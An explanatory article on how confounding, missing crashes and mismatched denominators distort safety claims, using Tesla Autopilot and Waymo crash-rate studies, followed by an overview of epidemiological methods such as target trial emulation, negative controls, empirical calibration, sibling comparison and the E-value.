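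The same imbalance can hide harm. If the system raised the crash rate by 50% on both kinds of road, its overall rate would be 0.975, still 37% below the rate for manual driving. The crude comparison would show a problem only if the system more than doubled the crash rate on both kinds of road.

Reweighting corrects only for the categories the analyst uses. If drivers switch the system on in quiet suburbs but not in busy city centres, a single "city" category still mixes safe and dangerous streets.

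### Road type in Tesla's own figures

In Tesla's quarterly reports, the crash rate between July 2018 and March 2021 was on average 43% lower with Autopilot engaged than with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of that gap was due to differences in the roads driven.

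Tesla hadn't published its miles by road type, so Goodall used an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, which he treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the miles driven on Autopilot and 30% of the miles driven without it. He estimated the difference in danger from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

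With those inputs, the road mix alone would make Autopilot's crash rate 37% lower, because (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) is about 0.63. When Goodall adjusted both groups to the same road mix, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. In two of the 11 quarters, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the other group's.

The 10% figure is fragile. Many of the MIT miles were driven around Boston, and the data are from early 2018. The figure also depends heavily on how much more dangerous other roads are than freeways. If they were 3 times as dangerous instead of 2.01 times, Autopilot would look about 19% worse than driving without it. If they were 1.5 times as dangerous, it would look about 26% better.

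The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Tesla counts those in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys. Goodall used a broader category, severe and police-reportable crashes, which he judged closest to Tesla's. In SHRP 2, the rates for airbag crashes alone were similar on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) and elsewhere (26). Using those rates would leave Autopilot's advantage intact, but they come from only about nine crashes, too few to be reliable. Goodall's adjustment therefore shows that road type could explain most of the gap, but doesn't prove that it does.

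### Who drives, in what car, and when

Driver age also distorts comparisons between Teslas and the national average. In SHRP 2, drivers aged 16 to 24 had almost three times as many severe or police-reportable crashes per mile as those aged 40 to 54. The younger group makes up 12% of licensed drivers in the US but less than 1% of Tesla owners, according to a survey of 424 owners. Goodall had one age profile for all Tesla owners, so correcting for age raised the crash rates with and without Autopilot by about the same amount, 11%.

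The age of the cars has a similar effect. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, two US senators complain in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) that Tesla compares cars running its Full Self-Driving software, which still needs a supervising driver, with the average car on US roads. The average car is much older and often lacks safety features that new cars from other manufacturers also have. A fairer comparison would use new cars of similar price and size.

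Driving conditions also vary. Some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow, so more of their miles are driven in good weather. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, when a crash is more likely. Those moments then count as manual driving. Medical studies have had the same problem when people chose their own treatment. For example, healthier women were more likely to take hormone therapy after menopause.

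Tesla partly corrects for this by attributing a crash to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 55 crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. At least 43 of them happened within five seconds of the switch-off, so the shorter window catches most crashes of this kind but may miss some. With a longer window, however, some crashes that the driver caused after taking over are attributed to the system.

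### Crashes that nobody counts

Tesla learns about most crashes from a signal the car sends. NHTSA found that the signal needs mobile coverage and an undamaged antenna, and that Tesla largely receives data only when an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device has fired. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US. NHTSA also found that the signal had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

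Missing crashes bias a comparison when the share that goes missing differs with and without the system. If a fifth go missing in both cases, both recorded rates fall by a fifth and the risk ratio stays the same. But suppose both true rates are 1.0 per million miles, and 30% of crashes go missing with the system on but only 10% with it off, because more of the crashes with it on happen at high speed in rural areas with poor coverage. The recorded rates are then 0.7 and 0.9, which makes a system with no effect look 22% safer.

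Late reports make recent periods look safer than they were. NHTSA has asked why Tesla filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Any crash rate calculated before those reports arrived would have been too low.

Underreporting can also make a system look worse than it is. Goodall cites estimates that 15% of injury crashes in the US are not reported to the police, and another 9% are reported but not recorded in police databases. If a robotaxi company reports every crash and an analyst compares its total with uncorrected police records, human drivers will look safer than they are.

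### Missing and mismatched denominators

A crash rate also needs a denominator, usually miles driven, and the miles have to come from the same driving as the crashes. NHTSA makes companies report crashes involving automated systems but not how far those systems have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. Tesla publishes the average number of miles between crashes, but its quarterly reports gave neither the total miles nor the number of crashes.

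*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares Tesla's original crash rates with the revised ones it published in January 2023. Tesla had originally published two rates for driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features and one without them, and it replaced these with a single combined rate. The combined rate should fall between the original two, but in eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both.

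For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's old figures for driving without Autopilot were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without them. The new figure, which combines the two groups, was 101.6. Unless Tesla also changed the underlying counts, this would mean that about 99% of the miles driven without Autopilot were also driven without active safety features. That is hard to believe, because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive.

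The revision also made Autopilot look much better. Its crash rate for that quarter went from 51% below the rate with active safety features, under the old figures, to 79% below the rate for all other driving, under the new ones. Tesla said it had found double-counted events, invalid mileage records and reports of events in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall thinks Tesla may have left out some crashes with safety features on, but he could not tell without the crash and mileage totals.

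Companies can also compare different kinds of crash. According to the senators' letter, Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available. In an extreme case, if a company with an exactly average fleet compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes, its cars would look 82% safer, because only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag.

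### The 40% drop after Autosteer

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), also stated that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles had "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation".

They used data from Tesla on 43,781 cars and counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles. According to a footnote, the mileage included all the cars' driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the 40% figure the same day, and the company cited it again in March 2018 after another fatal crash.

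NHTSA hadn't published the data. Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm, requested them in February 2017, but NHTSA refused because it thought disclosure would probably harm Tesla's competitive position. The firm sued, and the government released the data in November 2018. The firm published its reanalysis in 2019 as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*.

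NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla's data instead had fields for two odometer readings, the last before installation and the first after it. The two readings matched in only 13% of the cars, so the exact mileage at installation was known for just those cars.

| Mileage record | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
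|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later reading | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |

Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records and barely affect the totals.

For the 14,260 cars with only a later mileage reading, NHTSA counted 15 crashes before Autosteer but no miles. For the 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings, it left out the roughly 58 million miles driven during the gaps. Leaving out miles makes a crash rate too high, and these omissions inflated the rate before Autosteer much more than the rate after it.

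By a rough calculation, if half of those 58 million miles came before installation, the drop shrinks from almost 40% to about 21%. If all of them did, the crash rate is about 16% higher after Autosteer than before. Neither calculation includes the unknown early miles of the 14,260 cars, which would further lower the crash rate before Autosteer.

Among the cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. That doesn't show Autosteer caused crashes. The figure comes from 96 crashes, and the 95% interval for the risk ratio, which accounts only for random error, runs from about 1.04 to 2.4. The data also leave out cars that were wrecked beyond repair before Autosteer became available, which makes the earlier period look safer than it was.

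The comparison is also biased in Autosteer's favour because Tesla had enabled automatic emergency braking before it released Autosteer, and some of the pre-Autosteer miles were driven without that braking. If the braking prevented crashes, some of its benefit is counted as Autosteer's. Quality Control Systems pointed out that NHTSA could have checked this by asking for data on similar Teslas that never got Autopilot. The firm also said it could not judge how trustworthy Tesla's data were, even for the cars with exact mileage.

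NHTSA had already distanced itself from the 40% figure by then. In May 2018, it called its analysis a "cursory comparison" and said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The investigators had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have called for further investigation. A rough check can be good enough for that, but Tesla had presented the result as a government finding that Autopilot reduced crashes.

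NHTSA said it was reviewing the reanalysis and would comment as appropriate, according to Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*. Tesla objected that Quality Control Systems had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars. Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems replied that the reanalysis accounted for every car and that the firm had put all the data online. Tesla's objection also does not address the main problem, which is that the other cars' records lacked the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

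NHTSA was much more critical of Autopilot in its *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed a later investigation. It reported on 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In 211 of those crashes, the front of a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot, about two million, in December 2023. The 956 crashes show how Autopilot can fail, but without mileage data they can't show whether people crash more often with it than without it.

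### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Nobody in Waymo's driverless taxis can switch the system off before a difficult junction, so the driving record includes its hardest miles. Waymo's researchers also take their crash data from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Their main difficulty is finding a fair benchmark, meaning the crash rate human drivers would have had on the same trips.

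By the end of October 2023, the taxis had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They had 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.80. That is about three crashes, compared with 20 expected at the benchmark rate. Even if the benchmark is right, random error means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 56% to 97%.

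If Waymo's taxis were no safer than human drivers and chance played no part, the benchmark would have to be nearly seven times too high. If Waymo had also been lucky, a benchmark 2.3 times too high could be enough. Errors of that size can happen when analysts choose the wrong roads or the wrong city. On freeways, human drivers have about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Benchmarks for driverless cars originally covered only ordinary streets, but analysts have since added separate freeway rates for several urban areas. Formal tests for confounding can help show whether the remaining differences are large enough to matter.

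Benchmark errors can bias a single study in both directions. Goodall describes a 2017 comparison in which Teoh and Kidd counted every Waymo crash serious enough for a police report, but only those human crashes that the police had recorded, which made Waymo look worse. They also compared Waymo with drivers in the SHRP 2 study, apparently without correcting for its large share of very young and very old drivers, whose higher crash rates made Waymo look better.

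Critics also point to harms that crash counts leave out, which a company could cause even with an excellent crash record. The senators want NHTSA to collect data on cars that block emergency vehicles or break traffic laws, and they cite a news report that five Waymos had blocked first responders during a shooting.

The risk of death is harder to measure because deaths are so rare. Goodall cites an estimate that 100 automated cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes was no worse than the national average. The 7.14 million miles could therefore provide good evidence about injuries but almost none about the risk of death.

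### What a company can establish with open data

Outsiders can correct many of the choices in a company's crash study if they have the data. They can recount the crashes from federal reports and rebuild the human benchmark from police records. Mileage is harder to verify because federal rules don't require companies to report it, although California does for companies that test automated cars there. Outsiders also need the details in the crash reports. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts those details as confidential business information.

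A company can establish that its cars had fewer crashes of a certain severity than people driving on similar roads in the same cities and years, if outsiders can check the crashes, the miles and the benchmark. This supports a safety claim only for those conditions, not for snow, a new city or the period after a major software update. The company should also choose the benchmark before it sees the results, because otherwise it could try several and publish the most flattering one.

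Even when a safety claim comes from an organization independent of the company, outsiders need the data to check it. NHTSA is independent of carmakers, but for almost two years nobody outside could check its 40% figure. Within 11 weeks of the government releasing the data, Quality Control Systems found that mileage data were missing and published its reanalysis.

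## Methods for testing whether confounding explains a result

Goodall could correct Tesla's crash rates for road type because other studies had measured how people drive on different roads. But often nobody has measured the factor that matters. Insurance records rarely show how frail or wealthy a patient is, or whether she takes her pills, and any of these can make a drug look safer than it is. Epidemiologists have ways to look for the effect of such factors without measuring them, and to work out how strong the factors would have to be to explain a result. In drug research, they can sometimes check their conclusions against a randomised trial.

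### Target trial emulation

To emulate a target trial, researchers describe the randomised trial they would have run if they could, including who could join, which treatments they would compare, when follow-up would start and end, and which outcomes they would count. They then follow that plan as closely as existing records allow to estimate the effect the trial would have measured.

Writing the plan down also prevents some errors unrelated to frailty or income. One is immortal time bias, which arises when people must survive for a while before they can count as exposed. Suppose 2,000 patients leave hospital, and half of them are due to start a new drug three months later. The drug has no effect, and 4% of the surviving patients die every three months. After the first three months, 40 of those due to start the drug have died without taking it. If an analyst counts only people who took the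 drug as users, and follows everyone from discharge, those 40 deaths are counted among the non-users. After a year, 11.5% of users and 18.3% of non-users have died, so the drug seems to cut the risk of death by 37%. An emulation avoids this by comparing patients who start the drug with patients who start a different one, and following each patient from the day of the first prescription.

The plan does not remove confounding, so researchers usually calculate a propensity score, the probability that a patient with certain recorded characteristics would get the new drug rather than the other one. They then match patients with similar scores who took different drugs. This makes the two groups alike in their recorded characteristics, but not in unrecorded ones unless those are correlated with the recorded ones.

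The FDA funded RCT-DUPLICATE, a test of the method. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* that the team emulated 32 drug trials in three US insurance databases. The team chose trials that could be emulated with the records, tried to balance the groups on more than 100 patient characteristics, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes between the drugs. It later split the 32 emulations into those that had copied the trial's design closely and those that had not.

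| | All 32 | 16 closer copies | 16 looser copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trials' results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance would allow | 75% | 88% | 69% |

For the last row, they divided the gap between the two results (on a logarithmic scale) by its standard error:

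z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database)

A value of z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as disagreement. By this test, the database study of the diabetes drug saxagliptin disagreed with the SAVOR-TIMI trial. In the trial, the drug neither raised nor lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths (ratio 1.00), but the database study gave a ratio of 0.81. The gap is 0.21 on the log scale with a standard error of 0.067, so z is about 3.2.

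The databases had no placebo group, so the team had compared saxagliptin with a much cheaper class of established drugs. They expected bias because people who get an expensive new drug tend to be better off, and insurance claims contain little information about income. Before matching on recorded characteristics, the ratio was 0.65, so matching removed only about half of the error. For two related drugs, the same kind of comparison gave ratios of 0.89 and 0.90, while the trials had found 0.98 and 1.02. All three errors made the new drug look protective. With a bias as large as saxagliptin's, a drug that raised the risk by 20% would show a ratio of 0.97 and appear harmless.

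The agreement figures look somewhat better than they are. A correlation would stay high even if every database result were 20% too low. The 75% for statistical significance includes "partial" agreement, which the team gave when a trial had aimed to show that a drug was no worse than its rival and the database study met that standard too, even if it also made the drug look better. In one such case, the EINSTEIN PE trial of a blood thinner, the trial's ratio was 1.12 and the database's was 0.67. Without partial agreement the 75% falls to 56%. (Schneeweiss has also been a consultant for Aetion, whose software the team used.)

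When a database study and a trial disagree, the trial may be the one that is wrong. EINSTEIN PE had a sister trial, EINSTEIN DVT, with an almost identical design, which found a ratio of 0.68. The databases gave similar ratios for both trials, 0.67 and 0.75, so chance may have skewed the EINSTEIN PE result. Some of the database studies that copied their trial less closely also answered a different question from it, so a mismatch in those cases doesn't prove confounding. For instance, several trials of lung drugs took patients off their existing medicine on the day of randomisation, which doctors don't normally do and which could make patients temporarily worse.

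The team devised the split into closer and looser copies after the fact, so it deserves some suspicion, but it has held up in a wider sample. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 emulations from 49 studies, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation with the trials was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 close copies. In 79% of all pairs, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* (Hong, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) found about the same share, 80%, among studies that had not set out to copy a trial.

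On average, the 106 emulations were close to the trials, with ratios 3% lower, but those that used insurance claims gave ratios 11% lower (95% interval 2% to 19%). By Wang and colleagues' own definition, this means that the databases showed fewer bad outcomes on the treatment than the trials did, although they describe it as underestimating the treatment's effect. An error in this direction makes a treatment look safer than it is.

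Only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, and researchers who know a trial's answer can adjust their study until it matches, perhaps without noticing. The RCT-DUPLICATE team therefore also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) show results for six of them, with four predictions passing the z test. The best prediction was for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes drug. The database ratio was 0.54 before matching and 0.85 after, and the trial found 0.86. The prediction for the PRONOUNCE trial also passed, but that is much weaker evidence. The trial stopped early, and its interval of 0.59 to 2.79 was so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

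One of the two misses concerned safety. The COBRRA-VTE trial compared bleeding on two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. Patients on rivaroxaban bled about 2.3 times as often as those on apixaban in the trial, but only 1.5 times as often in the database (apixaban-to-rivaroxaban ratios of 0.44 and 0.67). The team had classed the database study as a close emulation of the trial.

Where no trial exists, nobody can tell from the emulation alone whether the case resembles SOUL or COBRRA-VTE. The team proposes starting with a related question that a trial has already answered, measuring how far the database result differs from the trial's, and allowing for an error of that size when using the same data and methods on the new question. This requires the two errors to be similar, which the team calls an "untestable assumption". The assumption is easier to accept when the new question concerns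 the same drug after knee surgery instead of hip surgery than when it concerns different patients and a different comparison drug.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which researchers already know the exposure has no effect. They test it using the same data and analysis as the real question. If the analysis shows an effect anyway, something other than the exposure must be producing it. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives two examples. Jackson and colleagues checked whether influenza vaccine seemed to prevent hospital stays for injuries, and Schuemie and colleagues checked whether the choice between two blood thinners seemed to affect ingrown nails.

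Research on influenza vaccine is the classic example of confounding. US cohort studies had reported that vaccination cut deaths from all causes among older people by 47%, according to *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations*. If influenza causes, say, a tenth of deaths in a winter, even a perfect vaccine could cut total deaths by only a tenth, so something else must explain most of the reported reduction. Presumably, people close to death don't go out to get vaccinated.

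The months before influenza arrives make a good test for confounding, because the vaccine has nothing to prevent yet. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* followed about 140,000 people aged 65 and over in Manitoba, Canada, through six influenza seasons. The vaccine's apparent protection was higher before the influenza season than during it. It was also higher against death from any cause than against hospital stays for respiratory illness, although influenza accounts for a larger share of those hospital stays than of deaths.

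Adjusting for age, income, illnesses and doctor's visits made the vaccine appear more protective, probably because two confounders had biased the result in opposite directions. People with a recorded illness are more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look less effective, but very frail people are less likely to, which makes it look more effective. Adjusting for recorded illness removes only the first bias, which had been offsetting the second. Adjusting for many variables therefore does not guarantee a more accurate result.

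A negative control can also give a rough correction. If vaccinated people die at 0.60 times the rate of others before the season and at 0.55 times the rate during it, dividing 0.55 by 0.60 gives 0.92, which lowers the estimated reduction in deaths from 45% to 8%. This only works if the bias is equally strong in both periods, and the bias may fade over the winter as the frailest unvaccinated people die.

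Some researchers disputed what the early "protection" showed. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, cites Nichol and colleagues' objection that many frail patients do get vaccinated, and Hak and colleagues' suggestion that some influenza circulates outside the official season, in which case the off-season period isn't a true negative control. But when Wong and colleagues reanalysed a database with an instrumental variable, something that affects whether people get vaccinated but not otherwise their health, the off-season effect disappeared, which is hard to explain if off-season influenza was causing it. A randomised trial in people over 60 found that the vaccine prevented 58% of symptomatic, laboratory-confirmed influenza, so the evidence of confounding doesn't mean that the vaccine is useless.

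Passing a negative control is weaker evidence than failing one, because the control can only detect confounders that also affect the control outcome. Income, for example, may affect heart attacks without affecting ingrown nails. Wang and Schneeweiss checked 35 control outcomes, some with a known effect and some with none, and 83% came out as expected. But their table shows six emulations whose pooled result differed from the trial by more than chance, and in five of those the control outcome had also come out as expected. For saxagliptin, the control was severe low blood sugar, which the drug was expected to make less common, and the ratio in the database was 0.37. An effect that large would have shown up with or without a 19% bias, so the check could not have caught the error.

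Researchers can also add a second kind of control, an exposure that cannot affect the real outcome. If this exposure is associated with an outcome that it can't affect, only a shared hidden factor can connect them, and the strength of the association gives information about that factor. *Negative controls and how to use them* describes how to use both controls to adjust the original result. The adjusted result depends on choosing two good controls and on an assumed form for the equation that links them.

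### Empirical calibration

A single negative control may show a false association by chance. Empirical calibration uses dozens of controls to measure how far estimates from a given database and method usually are from the truth. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, a study of whether certain antibiotics damage the body's main artery, used 38 drugs with no known effect on it, including vitamin C, the allergy drug cetirizine and the diarrhoea drug loperamide. The researchers analysed each one in the same way. Without bias, the 38 ratios should differ from 1 only by chance.

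The analyst takes the average μ of the controls' log ratios and their spread τ beyond what chance explains. For a new drug with log ratio θ and standard error σ, the test statistic changes from θ/σ to

z = (θ − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

If a study finds a risk ratio of 1.30 with a standard error of 0.10 on the log scale, the usual test gives z = 2.6, which is statistically significant. But if the risk ratios for the negative controls average 1 with a spread of 0.20 on the same scale, accounting for that spread lowers z to 1.2, which is not significant. In such a database, the usual test would give a significant result for 38% of drugs with no effect, when it should do so for only 5%. Adding patients would raise that percentage, because it would reduce the standard error but not the spread among the controls.

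Calibration can make a drug look either safer or less safe. A study might find a ratio of exactly 1.0, again with a standard error of 0.10, in a database where the controls centre on 0.8 with a spread of 0.10. People who take new drugs in this database seem to do better whatever the drug. If the bias is the same for the drug in question, the corrected ratio is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.65. A study that seemed to show no added risk is then compatible with a 65% increase.

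But calibration also makes real harm harder to find. With the spread of 0.20 from the earlier example, the usual test would have an 83% chance of flagging a drug that raises the risk by 50%, while the calibrated test would have a 44% chance. A company that reports "no significant risk after calibration" should therefore also publish the calibrated interval.

The negative controls are the weak point of this method. *A curated and standardized adverse drug event resource* describes choosing them partly by checking that patients and doctors have not reported the side effect unusually often for that drug. But an absence of reports can mean that nobody looked. The controls may also not share the bias that affects the drug being studied. If doctors avoid one antibiotic in patients with weak arteries, for example, the results for vitamin C will not reveal it. Calibrating confidence intervals, unlike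 calibrating significance tests, also formally requires positive controls with known effects above 1, to check whether the error changes with the size of the effect.

### Sibling comparison

When researchers suspect that something about a family distorts a result, they can compare siblings whose mother took a drug in one pregnancy but not in another. The mother's genes, and usually the family's income and neighbourhood, are the same in both pregnancies, so they can't easily explain a difference between the children.

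*Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues, 2024) applied this to paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen or Tylenol. The study used records on 2.48 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019, about 186,000 of them with recorded exposure in the womb. The figures are hazard ratios, which compare how fast diagnoses accumulate and can be read here like risk ratios.

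| Diagnosis | Full cohort (95% interval) | Siblings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05 to 1.10) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) |

In the full cohort, the difference in autism was about 0.09 percentage points. Among siblings the difference disappeared, and autism did not become more likely as the dose rose. Compared with no use, the ratios for low, medium and high use were 0.85, 0.96 and 0.88. The authors concluded that family factors may explain the association in the full cohort. A study cited in *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a 2026 meta-analysis, gives some direct support for this. It found that mothers with more genetic variants linked to ADHD were somewhat more likely to take paracetamol late in pregnancy.

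Sibling comparisons give wider intervals because only families in which the mother's use changed between pregnancies contribute information. They also don't remove confounding from differences between those pregnancies. A mother may have taken a painkiller in one pregnancy because she had a fever or a bad infection, and if the illness affects the child's development, the comparison attributes that effect to the painkiller. The Swedish data may contain another example. Healio's *Study refutes link between acetaminophen use in pregnancy and autism, ADHD* (2024) reports that aspirin use was associated with a lower risk of some of the outcomes among siblings. Renee Gardner, a co-author of the study, suggested that this could be because doctors give aspirin to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

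The more serious problem is missing data on use. Paracetamol is sold without prescription, and Karolinska Institutet (2024), where some of the authors work, notes that the study missed any non-prescription use that women did not report to their midwives. Only 7.5% of the children had a recorded exposure. Errors like this bias results towards "no effect", usually more strongly in sibling comparisons.

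Under-recording can make an association fade among siblings even without confounding, as a made-up case shows. Suppose half of all women took paracetamol in pregnancy and the records caught 15% of that use at random, which gives the same 7.5%. Suppose too that 80% of women who took it in one pregnancy also took it in the other, and that it raises the risk of autism by 10%. Then 46% of the "unexposed" children in the full cohort would really have been exposed, as would 77% of the "unexposed" siblings of exposed children. The full cohort would show a ratio of 1.05 and the siblings 1.02, and 1.02 is well within the interval the study found.

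I would not read this as a case against paracetamol, and neither the 50% nor the 80% comes from Sweden.

A 10% increase would be small, about 1.3 extra diagnoses per 1,000 children. The Swedish study is good evidence against a large effect but provides little evidence about a very small one.

The question became political in September 2025, when President Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol. The FDA began changing the label to mention a possible link with autism, while stating that a causal relationship had not been established. Researchers still disagree about how to weigh the evidence. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, calls the Swedish cohort the highest-quality evidence available. Other results suggest a link. In one, cited in the meta-analysis *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, children with more paracetamol in their umbilical-cord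 blood had 2.25 to 2.86 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis. Measuring the drug in blood avoids missing unreported use, but cord blood reflects only the time shortly before birth, and the meta-analysis says that familial confounding needs investigating.

### The E-value

The E-value measures how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both the exposure and the outcome to explain a result away, whereas the other methods look for signs of confounding. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes it as a generalisation of an argument by Cornfield and colleagues, who in 1959 answered the claim that some unknown trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had roughly ten times the risk of lung cancer, and nobody could name a trait with a strong enough link to both.

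Let *a* be the risk ratio linking the hidden factor to the exposure, and *b* the one linking it to the outcome. The most that the factor can distort a risk ratio is

B = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

If both links have the same strength E, this becomes E²/(2E − 1). Setting it equal to the observed risk ratio and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2 = 3.41. To produce the whole result, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.41 with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything the analyst adjusted for. For ratios below 1, we first take the inverse, so a ratio of 0.6 becomes 1.67 and the E-value is 2.72. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* adds that odds ratios and hazard ratios can go straight into the formula if fewer than 15% of people have the outcome. For common outcomes, the analyst needs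 to convert them first, which for an odds ratio means taking its square root. Skipping this step makes a result look more robust to confounding than it is. An odds ratio of 4, for example, would give an E-value of 7.46 instead of 3.41.

A safety claim usually rests on a ratio near 1. For a ratio of exactly 1, the formula gives E = 1 because there is no effect to explain away, so it is more useful to calculate how strong a factor would have to be to hide a harm. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the study shows 1.0, the distortion is 1.5/1.0 = 1.5, which gives E = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37. To hide the harm, the factor must either raise risk and be more common among people who did not use the product, or lower risk and be more common among those who did.

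Random error reduces the amount of confounding needed. If the study's 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 1.25, a ratio of 1.25 is already compatible with the data, so confounding only has to account for the remaining 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, which takes a factor of 1.69.

Whether a factor of 2.37 is likely depends on the subject. In the Tesla data, road type alone could have hidden a 50% increase in crashes. Drivers without Autopilot did ten times as large a share of their miles off the freeway, where the crash rate was twice as high. The weaker of these two links, the doubled crash rate, is below 2.37, but a stronger link on one side can make up for a weaker one on the other. If *a* is 1.8, for instance, *b* has to be 4.

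Critics object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. It contains no information about whether a hidden factor strong enough to explain the result exists, yet it looks like the result of a test. It also covers one hidden factor at a time, while real studies may have several. Two independent factors with links of about 1.75 each could produce as much bias as a single factor with links of 2.37. The E-value also doesn't account for missing crashes, unreported pill use or unpublished studies.

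The E-value can also make a result look too fragile. The formula for B gives the largest possible distortion, which occurs only if everyone in one group has the hidden factor. If 47% of non-users and 20% of users have it, with both links still at 2.37, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.16, so the study would still show part of the harm.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur accept that people misuse the E-value, which VanderWeele introduced with Peng Ding in 2016. They want researchers to report it for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, to name the unmeasured factors they have in mind, and to compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether an E-value of 2.37 should reassure or worry them. For a study of a drug in older people, the comparison would mean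 finding out how strongly frailty predicts death in other data, and how much less often doctors prescribe such drugs to frail patients.

### What each method can and can't find

| Method | What it detects | What it assumes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trial emulation | Errors of design, such as immortal time bias, and confounding by recorded factors | The records contain the important confounders and measure the outcome well | Confounding by unrecorded factors such as income |
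| Negative control | Bias that also affects a comparison with a known answer | The exposure cannot affect the control, and the control shares the confounder | Confounders specific to the real question |
| Empirical calibration | The usual error of a database and method | The new question has the same kind of error as the controls | Unusual biases, and real harms smaller than the usual error |
| Sibling comparison | Confounding by genes, income and other things that families share | Siblings differ in exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and the records of exposure are good | Differences between pregnancies, and harm hidden by unrecorded use |
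| E-value | How strong a hidden factor would have to be | Confounding is the only error | Whether such a factor exists |

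## What repeatedly revised findings in medicine and nutrition show

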